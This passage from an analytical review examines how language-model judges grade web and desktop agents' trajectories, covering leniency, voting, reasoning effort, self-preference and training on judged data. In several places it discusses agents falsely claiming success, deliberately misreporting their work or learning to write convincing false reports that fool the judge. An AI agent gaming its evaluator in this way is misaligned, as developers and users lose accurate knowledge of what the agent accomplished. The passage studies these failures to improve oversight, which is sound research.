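Few studies directly measure how common such tasks are, but screening gives some idea. For *OSReward*, annotators explored the software and wrote about 1,500 instructions, sometimes with help from AI tools. Other annotators then removed those that were ambiguous, impossible to answer or unrelated to what the software offered, leaving about 800. Nearly half of the instructions were removed even though their writers had explored the software, so unscreened instructions from a model are unlikely to be much better.

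In a separate collection of Windows tasks for training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote new instructions based on screenshots from earlier attempts. Filtering reduced the 5,000 instructions to 2,192, but it also removed near-duplicates, so the share removed isn't a defect rate.

Task instructions can look clear but omit a requirement for passing. In one VisualWebArena template, the instructions were to find an item with certain features, but agents also had to open the item's page to pass. An agent that pointed out the right item in the search results had arguably done what the user asked, yet it failed. Another template described a change to a listing without mentioning that the agent had to submit it. Andrade and colleagues added the missing requirements to the instructions. Together with repairs to faulty checks and wrong answers, this helped raise the share of human-confirmed successes that passed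 the checks from 58% to 92%.

People wrote those tasks for a public benchmark, and the gaps remained until someone compared the checks with human labels. In a pipeline where one model both writes the task and judges the result, nothing would reveal the gaps. The judge would fill each one with its own assumption, which might change from one attempt to the next.

Other instructions, like the request for a table through Resy, don't specify exactly what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues also ask whether an agent has answered "where is NeurIPS 2025 being hosted?" if it omits the conference's secondary venue in Mexico City. They advise judges to focus on the user's main purpose and forgive small deviations, such as rounding $5.95 to $6.

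Most published accuracy figures exclude ambiguous tasks. *OSReward* removed ambiguous instructions before testing any judge, so its top accuracy of nearly 90% applies to tasks that people had already cleaned. For *WindowsWorld*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write office tasks for 16 fictional professionals, such as accountants and software engineers. Four annotators also rejected any tasks with several valid interpretations or subjective success criteria. The resulting benchmark has 181 tasks across 17 Windows applications.

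Li and colleagues also kept some impossible tasks to test whether agents would notice. These tasks involve missing files, dead web addresses or accounts that the agent can't log in to, and the agent succeeds by reporting that the task can't be done. The published percentages imply that there are 12 such tasks. In 14 of the 18 combinations of model and input that Li and colleagues tested, the agent got credit for at most one.

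An agent built by UiPath had the best result, six of 12. It completed none of the harder tasks that were possible, and Li and colleagues attribute its high score to how often it declared tasks incomplete. They interpret the other agents' low scores as a sign that those agents tend to wrongly conclude that they have succeeded. That may be part of the explanation, but an agent that ran out of its 20 steps would also have received no credit.

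The *WindowsWorld* judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, agreed well with human graders, with a kappa of 0.83 on final verdicts. All 100 tasks in that comparison were possible, so it didn't test whether the judge can tell an agent that honestly reports failure from one that gave up too early.

Judges also work under conflicting rules about what an impossible task requires. An agent might search OpenStreetMap for a cinema's showtimes and correctly report that the site doesn't have them. *OSReward*'s prompt counts an unavailable page or other lasting obstacle as a failure, however sensibly the agent behaved. *WindowsWorld* would give the agent full credit. So would the more detailed prompt that Andrade and colleagues tried on the deodorant task, because it accepts a statement that the information isn't available. Rosset and colleagues score the agent's process and its result separately, so it could earn full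 marks for process and still fail on the result.

How the judge scores impossible tasks affects what the agent learns. If the judge counts every attempt at an impossible task as a failure, the agent never sees an example of a correct refusal. If it accepts "not available" as a success, the agent can pass a difficult task by saying it can't be done, much as the weak agent on WebArena did when it guessed "N/A". To prevent that, the judge would have to know whether the task was possible, and it can't tell from the trajectory of an agent that gave up after two clicks.

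## Experiments that change the judge's prompt, inputs or settings

Several studies have tested whether a clearer prompt, a better view of the screen or a second opinion would prevent many of these mistakes. They gave a judge the same attempts again with one thing changed.

### Labels and instructions

Andrade and colleagues ran most of their variations on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same web and desktop attempts as their main test. Their standard prompt asks the judge to reason step by step and then choose between success, partial success and failure. The last column gives the calculated share of accepted web attempts that had really succeeded. If every attempt were accepted, this share would be 47%.

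| Judge setting | Successes accepted, web | Failures caught, web | Failures caught, desktop | Precision, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 90% | 47% | 63% | 60% |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 44% | 60% | 59% |
| Only two labels, success or failure | 90% | 36% | 61% | 55% |
| Detailed advice for each kind of web task | 83% | 53% | Not tested | 61% |
| Most common of eight verdicts | 92% | 48% | 62% | 61% |
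| Extended reasoning | 90% | 55% | 73% | 64% |
| Extended reasoning, most common of eight | 91% | 55% | 71% | 64% |

Removing the "partial success" label lowered failure recall by 11 points on the web tasks. The judge had been giving that label, which counted as a rejection, to doubtful attempts. A pipeline can therefore make its judge stricter by offering a middle label and discarding the attempts that receive it. On these web tasks, doing so discarded no additional successful attempts.

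Finer scales did not help further. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 ways of asking for the verdict, including scores from 1 to 10, true-or-false statements, and five levels of confidence. They also reworded, reversed and shuffled the options, which are common remedies for judges that favour a particular position or phrase. They report how often the judge gave each verdict under these templates, but do not report failure recall for each template. On average, the judge called about 70% of attempts successful, and 72% when it had only two labels. The expected share was 57%, but the agent's success rate elsewhere in the paper is 47%, so the real excess may be larger. The judge rarely chose "uncertain", even on ambiguous attempts.

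The detailed advice came from the prompt that warned about unsorted search results, with which the judge still accepted the deodorant purchase. The advice raised failure recall by six points but lowered the share of successes the judge accepted by seven, so precision barely changed. The judge became stricter but not much better at telling successes from failures. With this prompt, the judge saw only the final screenshot and the list of actions, so the advice might have worked better with the full set of images.

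Giving the judge a web search tool was no more useful. Failure recall on the web tasks fell from 47% to 44%. When the judge used extended reasoning, adding search raised failure recall from 55% to 61%, but the share of successes it accepted fell from 90% to 73%. Most of these verdicts depend on what the agent did on a particular page, which a web search can't show.

### Why repeated votes don't help

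A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same attempt. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks unlikely words. Andrade and colleagues collected eight verdicts per attempt at a high temperature of 1.5 and kept the most common one. Failure recall changed by only one point on each benchmark.

Voting strengthens whichever verdict the judge is more likely to give. If each vote is independently correct with probability $q$, the chance that most of nine votes are correct is

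$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{9-k}$$

The majority vote is correct with probability 0.90 when $q$ is 0.7, but only 0.10 when $q$ is 0.3. Voting therefore removes most of the errors in the first case and most of the correct verdicts in the second. On failed web attempts, a single sampled verdict was correct 48% of the time. That average combines attempts that the judge nearly always gets right with others that it nearly always gets wrong. Extra votes make the verdicts on both kinds more consistent, so the average barely changes.

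Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found much the same with a text-only judge of a customer-service agent. Taking the majority of three verdicts tripled the running time, from 10 to 30 seconds per attempt, and overall failure recall went from 86% to 84%. The majority missed 42 of 50 faults in which the agent made an invented promise to the customer, and in 32 of those 42, none of the three verdicts flagged a problem.

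A majority vote discards some information, because an attempt with five acceptances out of eight is more doubtful than one with eight. Andrade and colleagues used 605 labelled web attempts to fit a curve that converts the share of favourable votes into a probability of success, then chose the cutoff that best separated successes from failures. On the remaining attempts, failure recall rose from 40% with a plain majority to 68%, while the share of successes accepted fell from 93% to 77%. Calculated precision rose from 58% to 68%. That gain is larger than any in the table, but the method requires eight verdicts per attempt and hundreds of reliable labels from the same kind of task.

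Asking the judge to state its confidence takes less compute, but calibrating those scores raised failure recall only from 37% to 40%. The judge put 74% of attempts in the top tenth of the scale, so no cutoff could separate them.

### Longer reasoning

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, helped more than any other single-verdict change in the table, but the benefit varied by model. For Qwen3-235B, it raised failure recall on the web tasks only from 47% to 50%.

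*OSReward* reports that longer reasoning helps weak judges more than strong ones. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.9 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the Qwen figures compare runs with and without extended reasoning, while the Claude figures compare a very high reasoning setting with the maximum. The Claude models had less room to improve partly because they already reasoned at length in the baseline.

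GPT-5.5 gives a slightly better idea of what a strong judge gains from more reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 89.5% at high and 90.4% at very high, a net gain of about 14 correct judgments across 1,019 attempts. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge caught more failures or recognized more successes, and a developer filtering training data would care mostly about the failures.

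### Taking away the agent's words

*OSReward* also reran twelve of its judges with different inputs. The usual input includes the last five screenshots, the agent's text and a red circle marking where the agent clicked. The last two columns below are calculated from the change in accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed. Because each verdict is yes or no, changing it either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong, so these two figures determine how many verdicts changed in each direction.

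| Change to the input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other screenshots, or no red circle | Under half a point | 5–7% | 2–4% | 2–4% |
| No thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| No thoughts or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% | 15.0% | 7.8% |

The changes included showing only the last three screenshots, or only the first and the last two. In a separate test, five judges received from one to sixteen screenshots, and their accuracy varied by two or three points without a trend.

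Removing all the agent's text reduced accuracy far more, especially on web tasks. The last few screenshots may no longer show, for example, the words an agent typed into a search box. Yet nearly 8% of verdicts changed from wrong to right. Some of those changes are noise, but the agent's account seems to mislead judges fairly often, although it helps them about twice as often. The judging prompt already includes a warning that the action history may contain false claims of success. Agents that deliberately misreport their work could also mislead a judge that relies on their account.

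*OSReward* attributes the judges' leniency to this dependence. That is plausible for false successes that end in a confident claim, but a drop in accuracy can't establish it, because accuracy counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together. Testing this would require checking whether judges catch more failures when they can't read the agent's claims.

The experiment also favours text in two ways. Judges saw screenshots only from the end of a long attempt, so the text was their only record of everything before it. The text conditions also removed words altogether, while the screenshot conditions always left at least one image.

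Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the final page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree, as both, or not at all. The share of failures accepted is calculated from the 27% success rate in their benchmark.

| What the judge saw of the final page | Precision | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Repetitive loops noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | About 16% | 18.5% |
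| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | About 20% | 46.4% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | About 18% | 16.8% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | About 18% | 59.1% |

Without any view of the page, the judge had a precision only about four points below its best. This fits the idea that judges rely mostly on the record of the agent's steps. It also reflects this benchmark, in which many failures are easy to recognise from that record because the agent ran out of steps. The final page presumably matters more on attempts that look finished.

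The last column shows that adding accurate information to a judge's input can make one of its verdicts worse. With a screenshot of the final page, the judge detected fewer than a fifth of the loops, in which the agent kept repeating itself, compared with more than half when it had only the agent's steps. The screenshot can't show the repetition, but it shouldn't hide it either. The judge's reports of loops were correct more often with the screenshot (about 92% of the time, against 78%), so the image may have raised its threshold for reporting one.

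### Stable averages and unstable labels

When *OSReward* reran a judge with the same prompt, inputs and temperature of 0.7, 6 to 9% of verdicts changed, but overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Suppose a judge accepts 5,000 of 10,000 attempts, and a rerun changes 700 verdicts, half in each direction. The judge still accepts 5,000, so the success rate based on its verdicts stays at 50%. But the rerun replaces 350 of the attempts in the training set with 350 others. This can affect the agent, which learns from individual attempts.

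The same figures suggest that most of a judge's mistakes persist across reruns. If a judge is wrong on 14% of attempts and a rerun changes 7% of its verdicts without affecting its accuracy, the rerun corrects 3.5% and gets another 3.5% wrong, so three-quarters of the original mistakes remain. This helps explain why voting achieves so little. It also shows why a low flip rate is no evidence that the labels are correct, since a judge that accepted every attempt would have a flip rate of zero.

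*OSReward* compares the 5 to 7% of verdicts that change with different screenshots to the 6 to 9% that change when a judge is rerun at a temperature of 0.7, and concludes that the screenshot effect is no more than noise. The 6 to 9% probably overstates the noise in the screenshot tests, which used greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next word. Rerunning a judge that way should change fewer verdicts, so some of the 5 to 7% may be a real effect of the images.

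Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee stable labels. When Mohammadi reran a judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, the verdict stayed the same on only 289 of 400 attempts. That judge was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. A judge that was given every step, with instructions to check each one, repeated its verdict on 392 of the 400. The first judge may have been less stable because its verdicts depended on small differences in wording and probability instead of on anything the agent had done wrong.

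### Where the handling of images mattered

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from changing how a judge reads screenshots. Its benchmark has 220 web tasks in English and Korean, and agents could take up to 50 steps. The judge had to decide whether the final answer completed the task, whether the agent had seen the evidence it needed, and whether that evidence supported the answer's main claims.

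In one example, a user asked what the health site WebMD had written about burnout. The agent reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a medical condition, but its search had returned only loosely related pages, and that statement never appeared on screen. A judge can catch this error only by comparing the answer with what each screen contained.

The main judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, the model that caught almost none of the hard failures in *OSReward*. In the recommended version, the model first writes down the text and visual details in each screenshot without assessing the attempt. It then compares the agent's claims with these notes. Overall, its verdicts matched human labels on 91% of 126 attempts.

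| Judge's input | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes extracted from the screenshots | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| Whole attempt as images, downsampled | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight images, with earlier transcribed text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight images only | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The judge model and the attempts were the same in every row, and the gap appears at every length, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the extraction stage also makes the model work through each screenshot before it decides, so the benefit could come from this closer reading as much as from having the evidence as text. Extraction also loses information. In one attempt, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes left out the relevant details, so the judge could no longer confirm them.

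These results are compatible with the small effect of screenshots in *OSReward*. That experiment changed which images the judge received but not how it had to read them, and the judge could also rely on the agent's thoughts and actions. Nam and colleagues did not accept the agent's thoughts as evidence, and the detail that settled a verdict could be on any of 50 screens. Their judge and the human annotators nearly always agreed on whether the task looked complete. They disagreed mostly about the supporting evidence, particularly in tasks that depended on images.

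In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), adding browser animations seemed to make a judge worse. GPT-4o had to choose which of two web agents had done better on a task, or call it a tie. It agreed with the original user's choice 79% of the time when it read only the agents' text records, 68% when it also received the animations, and 48% when it received only the animations.

This comparison is weak evidence that judges do better without images. The study used at most 25 tasks for it, so the fall from 79% to 68% amounts to two or three tasks. The human choices were also inconsistent. When new annotators judged the same pairs, their majority choice matched the original user's only 63% of the time, mostly because people differed on when to call a tie. The much lower result for animations alone is more convincing, but animations are poorly suited to showing small text, and choosing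 between two agents is a different task from deciding whether one of them succeeded.

### Comparing a faulty attempt with its clean original

Changing the attempt while keeping the judge fixed can show whether the judge responds to the mistake itself. Mohammadi did this with a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent handles refunds by calling software tools and there are no screenshots. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program then made single edits to create 300 faulty ones, such as a run where the agent refunds an order without checking whether the customer is eligible.

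In 200 of the faulty runs, the edit left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply could not detect these faults, because it read the same text as in the correct run. Such a judge, running on the open model Qwen2.5 14B, still rejected between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it rejected the correct runs just as often.

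The judge rejected 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 16 correct runs in which the order had already been refunded, but none of the 50 other correct runs in which the agent had passed an ineligible request to a human. Because the judge rejected most full-price refunds even when they were correct, faults that could occur only in refunds appeared easier to catch than faults spread across every kind of request. Looking only at failure recall for each type of fault might therefore make the judge seem good at spotting certain mistakes.

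Mohammadi's remedy is to subtract the judge's rejection rate on the clean originals, a measure called paired discrimination:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs rejected} - \text{share of their clean originals rejected}$$

A judge that rejects 70% of faulty runs and 70% of the originals scores zero. In the earlier notation, these shares are $1-F$ and $1-T$, so $\Delta$ equals $T-F$, which determines whether reinforcement learning moves in the right direction in the theory of Rad and colleagues. An ordinary benchmark also gives $T-F$, but its failed attempts differ from its successful ones in many ways. They may be longer or more repetitive, and a judge can score well by noticing that alone. Pairing each faulty run with its original removes those differences.

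The reply-only judge caught 61% of all 300 faults, but its paired discrimination was only 0.16. A judge built on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rejected 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a failure recall of 99% but a paired discrimination of about zero.

To separate the effects of inputs and instructions, Mohammadi gave the 14B model either the reply alone or every step, and told it either to judge the reply or to check each step. When the model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and rejected none of the 100 clean runs. Its paired discrimination on these faults was 1.00, compared with 0.69 when it saw every step but was told to judge the reply. With only the reply, paired discrimination was essentially zero under either instruction.

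Even the best combination often missed faults in the reply. One edit added an invented promise or statement to the end of an otherwise correct run, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order" when the record contained no subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

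The test used small models and a single artificial setting, and it counted breaches of procedure as faults even when the customer received the right refund. A judge asked only about task success could reasonably accept many of these cases. But the method would also work with screenshots. Xie and colleagues used a similar method with altered desktop attempts. Their judge's acceptance rates for harmless variants and near misses differed by 82 percentage points, and the length or clumsiness of the attempts explains little of that difference.

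## Whether a model is a worse judge of its own work

A developer can also change which model judges the work. Using the agent's own model is most convenient because it is already running, but this seems risky because the model may miss its own mistakes, as authors often do in their drafts. The main argument for using it is that checking whether a task was done correctly can take less skill than doing it.

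### Judging may be easier than doing

Zhou and colleagues cite Qwen2VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, as evidence that a model can usefully judge tasks it performs poorly. As an agent, it completed only 7.5% of the tasks on their self-hosted websites. But when it wrote the practice tasks and judged the attempts, another agent that learned from its verdicts improved. That agent was better than Qwen2VL-7B from the start, so it wasn't just catching up with a stronger model.

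This shows that a weak agent can be a useful judge, but not that it can judge its own work, because the agent in training was a version of LLaVA. A judge also doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, reinforcement learning improves an agent as long as the judge accepts successes more often than failures.

Zhou and colleagues also asked their judges only for a single verdict on the outcome, which is the easiest version of the task. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to decide whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, it hallucinated more often and rated steps too generously. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging a step is much harder than judging a result.

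Comparing a model's success rate as an agent with its accuracy as a judge is also misleading, because an agent that clicks at random completes almost no tasks, while a judge that guesses at random is right half the time. A model that completes 10% of tasks and judges 70% of attempts correctly may not be any better at judging than at acting.

For filtering, the asymmetry has to hold on failed attempts, which are mostly at tasks the model finds hard. In the main test by Andrade and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 47% of its own failures on web tasks. When an agent stops and declares success, its model has in effect already judged the attempt, so a self-judge is the same model judging it a second time.

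### When checking is as hard as doing

A judge can confirm at a glance that a product is in a shopping cart, but other tasks are harder to check. In one of the hard phone tasks in *OSReward*, the judge had to verify that a route led to the nearest open hospital and included a fuel stop. To confirm that a hospital is the nearest open one, the judge needs the distances and opening hours of the others, just as the agent did. If the agent never looked them up, even a perfect judge can only notice that they are missing.

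Some successes, such as a change inside a file the agent has since closed, leave no visible trace. *OSReward* compared eight judges with the functional checks of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. Wrong acceptances made up 88% of the judges' errors and were most common in applications where the screen doesn't show enough to verify the result.

Across three existing benchmarks, agreement with the functional checks depended much more on the platform than on the judge. The best judges came close to 90% on phones and within about six points of that on the web, but scored much lower on the desktop. The order of the platforms was the same for every judge. Faulty checks probably explain part of the desktop gap. Still, a model that judges phone tasks well may not judge spreadsheet tasks well.

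The judge can also misread the screen in the same way as the agent, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash miscounted the same objects in both roles. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from image captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro described wood in a picture as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. It then gave this caption full marks, although its average score for its own captions was 0.76 out of 1. Most of the other models scored the caption below their own averages.

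### Self-preference and shared blind spots

Gemini may have given that score because it saw the beekeeper again, which would be a shared blind spot, or because it favoured a caption that read like its own writing, which would be self-preference. These problems need different remedies, though people often treat them as one.

Self-preference should weaken if the judge can't recognise its own wording, for instance because the developer has removed or rewritten the agent's text. A blind spot would remain, because the judge would still misread the screen. The judge would also miss the same mistake when any other agent made it, and only a judge without that blind spot could catch the mistake.

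An experiment could first establish whether a model is a worse judge of its own attempts at all. Let models A and B attempt the same tasks, and have people label the results. Model A and an unrelated model C then judge every attempt. If $F_{XY}$ is the share of agent Y's failures that judge X accepts, A's excess leniency towards itself is

$$(F_{AA} - F_{AB}) - (F_{CA} - F_{CB})$$

The first bracket measures how much more often A accepts its own failures than B's. A's failures might be more convincing than B's, so the second bracket subtracts the same difference for the unrelated judge.

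A positive result could come from self-preference or a blind spot. To separate them, the researchers could have another model paraphrase both agents' text and then repeat the test. If the excess disappeared, self-preference probably caused it. If it remained, they could look for attempts where B made the same mistake as A, since a judge with a blind spot should accept B's version as readily as its own.

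Results from Andrade and colleagues allow a rough version of the first step, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as model A and UI-TARS as model B. The two agents attempted different tasks, so the comparison assumes that switching from web to desktop tasks affects all judges about equally.

| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures accepted (web) | UI-TARS's failures accepted (desktop) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
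| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 37% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 14% | 15 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 24% | 24 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 54% | 4 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted its own failures more often than those of UI-TARS, but the other three judges also accepted Gemini's failures more often, by an average of 14 points. Gemini's gap was only about two points larger than that average. The difference ranges from −8 to +12 points depending on which of the three it is compared with, so this test could easily miss a moderate effect. It mainly tests for blind spots, because none of the judges received the agent's reasoning, which would have been the easiest way for Gemini to recognise its own work.

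The iPhone audit by Jang and colleagues is also inconclusive, because GPT-5.4 Mini's agreement with people differed by only two attempts between its own work and Gemini's.

### Self-preference in short answers and captions

Much of the evidence on self-preference comes from short answers. Bias is hard to measure because a model might prefer its own answer for being better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing only answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 written prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. They treated answers to the same prompt as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25.

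Each model then chose between its own answer and one of equal quality twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model counted as preferring its own answer only if it chose that answer both times. Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the rate of these preferences. The baseline was the rate at which the model chose a designated answer both times when both answers came from other models.

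Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had scores near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most strongly, choosing its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, the strongest preference for others. Four of the nine models that favoured others rarely made the same choice when the order of the answers changed, so their scores are hard to interpret.

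The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Some of the apparent self-preference could therefore be a real difference in quality. The baseline also corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but probably not for preferences about style. A model that prefers long answers and also writes them would seem to favour itself, though it might rate another model's long answer just as highly.

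Koyama and colleagues had twelve vision-language models each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. To separate favouritism from generous scoring and good writing, the researchers standardised the average scores, first for each judge and then for each writer. The result is how many standard deviations a model's standardised score for its own captions lies above the average judge's score for the same captions.

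All 12 models scored above zero, with and without reference captions. With reference captions, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, which is close to the highest value possible with 12 judges. The score measures how unusual a model's rating of its own work is compared with the other judges' ratings, not how many points the model adds. If the other judges nearly agree, a small difference can produce a high score.

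Related models also tended to favour each other. Among the four models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 scores for one another's captions were above zero. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which inherited parts or training data from it. A developer who picks a different model from the same family as the judge may therefore still get biased scores.

Self-preference appeared in all 12 models here but in only eight of 20 in the other test, possibly because captions describe pictures. A model that misreads a picture while writing the caption may misread it again while scoring, and Koyama and colleagues' method would count that as self-preference. The two tests also used different models and measures, so this explanation is only a guess.

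Neither test measures how often a judge would accept its own failed attempt at a task. Choosing between two equally good answers can't produce a false positive, and a slightly inflated caption score might never change a pass-or-fail verdict.

### Judging its own steps and another agent's

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the question by having models judge agents' individual steps. In a simulated shop, two agents, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, answered customers and used software tools to look up and change orders. Qwen3-235B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B then judged the steps of both agents, so Qwen3-235B judged its own work as well as the other agent's, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the work of a closely related model. The study used only text, with no screenshots.

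The judges flagged any step they considered wrong. No judge flagged steps by the agent from its own model family significantly less often than steps by the agent from the other family. This is weak evidence against a bias towards the judge's own family, because one agent may have made more mistakes. All the judges found more errors by GPT-OSS-20B, so GPT-OSS-120B could have judged that agent less strictly and still have flagged it more often.

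Three annotators then checked the flags, which allows a better comparison. The table shows how many flags they confirmed as pointing to a real error, even if the judge explained the error badly.

| Judge | Confirmed errors by GPT-OSS-20B | Confirmed errors by Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 195 | 119 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 130 | 115 |
| Qwen3 | 105 | 77 |

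Nobody labelled the steps that no judge had flagged, so the total number of errors is unknown. That total is the same for every judge, however, so the number of errors each judge found can be compared. Compared with GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, Qwen3 found 54% as many errors in the other agent's work and 65% as many in its own, so it did relatively better on its own work. Compared with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, the figures are 81% and 67%, which makes it relatively worse on its own work. The data therefore show no consistent tendency for Qwen3 to miss its own errors.

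This evidence comes from one model in one text-based setting, where the judge doesn't have to read a screen and so can't repeat the agent's visual mistakes. Data from *OSReward* could be used to make the same comparison on visual tasks, because some of the models that attempted its phone tasks, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B, also served as judges.

### Why a different family is not enough

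Andrade and colleagues distinguish leniency from self-preference. Their judges approved flawed attempts even when the judge and agent came from different model families. Weaker judges were more lenient, and attempts by stronger agents were judged more leniently. They conclude that using a judge closer to the agent in ability can reduce leniency but not eliminate it, and that using a different model, or several, isn't enough.

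In their figures for the Gemini agent, the judge's ability mattered much more than whether it was related to the agent. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 are both unrelated to the agent, but Llama accepted more of its failures than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, while GPT-5 accepted only about half as many as Gemini.

An independent judge can also become inadequate during training. Zhou and colleagues, for example, kept their judge unchanged while the agent improved. If leniency grows as the agent gets stronger, a judge that was good enough at the start may not be by the end.

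*OSReward* found that pairs of judges from the same family agreed only slightly more than pairs from different families, with an average kappa of 0.731 versus 0.709 across its 27 judges. The gap would probably be larger if models in each family shared many errors that other families didn't make. But models in the same family can differ in strictness, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini do, and this lowers their agreement even if they misread the same screens.

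### What a vote can and can't fix

Combining several judges seems to reduce self-preference substantially. Koyama and colleagues combined five of their models into a panel, using weights fitted to human ratings of captions. The models' average self-preference score was about 1.8 when each judged its own captions and close to zero when the panel judged them.

However, the panel was not clearly more accurate than GPT-4o alone. Its rank correlation with human ratings was slightly higher on one set of captions (56.4 versus 56.1 out of 100) and lower on another (59.0 versus 61.5). The models' favouritism cancelled out because each favoured a different writer, but errors they share can't cancel this way.

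On agent trajectories, the top judges in *OSReward* had a kappa of about 0.71 with one another. This agreement doesn't prove that they share errors, because accurate judges often agree simply by both being right. Two judges that were each right 89% of the time and made independent mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.6.

The voting results are more informative because they indicate that the judges made many of the same mistakes. The three best judges were each right on nearly 90% of attempts. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 97%. The actual vote beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point and cost several times as much.

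Yet on 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. *OSReward* takes this as a sign that the difficulty is knowing which judge to trust. But the figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because a judge that accepts every attempt and another that rejects every attempt would together reach 100%.

Some judges in the pool were fairly close to those extremes. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successes, and GPT-5.2 caught 92.2% of the failures. These rates imply that on at least 95% of the attempts, at least one of the two was right. Most of the 99% could therefore come from differences in strictness, even if no judge noticed anything the others missed.

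A pipeline that filters training data, unlike a benchmark, can discard attempts on which the judges disagree. To build a training set for new judges, *OSReward* kept only trajectories on which several strong judges nearly all agreed, about 85% of those judged. This filter removes many doubtful verdicts but also many of the harder attempts, and it can't remove a failure that every judge accepts.

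## Training experiments on judged data

A judge that makes many of these mistakes can still improve an agent. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested their web agent on 208 tasks, scoring it with functional checks instead of a model judge. The tasks used self-hosted WebArena copies of a map, a forum and a shop. The forum and shop tasks had been simplified because open models had failed nearly all of the originals.

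The agent, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, solved 18.0% of these tasks after warm-up training on Claude's demonstrations. It then attempted model-written tasks and was trained on the attempts that a judge accepted. In each of the last three rows below, a single model wrote the training tasks and judged the attempts.

| Task writer and judge | Its own success rate as an agent | LLaVA's success rate after training |
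|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | – | 18.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 7.5% | 23.1% |

Even Qwen2VL-7B's verdicts produced most of the improvement that Claude's did. The three trained agents' scores differ by at most six tasks, too few to rank the judges. The gain from 18.0% to 24.6% is only about 14 tasks, so chance could explain part of it in a single test. But all three agents improved, and each figure averages tests from several rounds of training.

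The gain probably came from the judge's selection. An agent that imitates all of its own attempts should improve little, because it mostly relearns what it already does. It needs a sample with a higher share of good attempts than it normally produces, and a judge can provide one if it accepts successes more often than failures. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version on unfiltered attempts, which would have tested this explanation directly.

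### Testing an agent with its training judge

The same work reports larger gains on live websites. On WebVoyager tasks, the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 22.3%, and the 34-billion-parameter agent's rose from 22.2% to 33.0%. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had been the judge during training, also scored these tests.

This makes the WebVoyager result weaker evidence. Training encourages any behavior that raises Claude's acceptance rate, whether the agent completes more tasks or gets Claude to accept more failures as successes. Learning to write more convincing false reports would have raised the agent's WebVoyager score but not its score on the functional checks.

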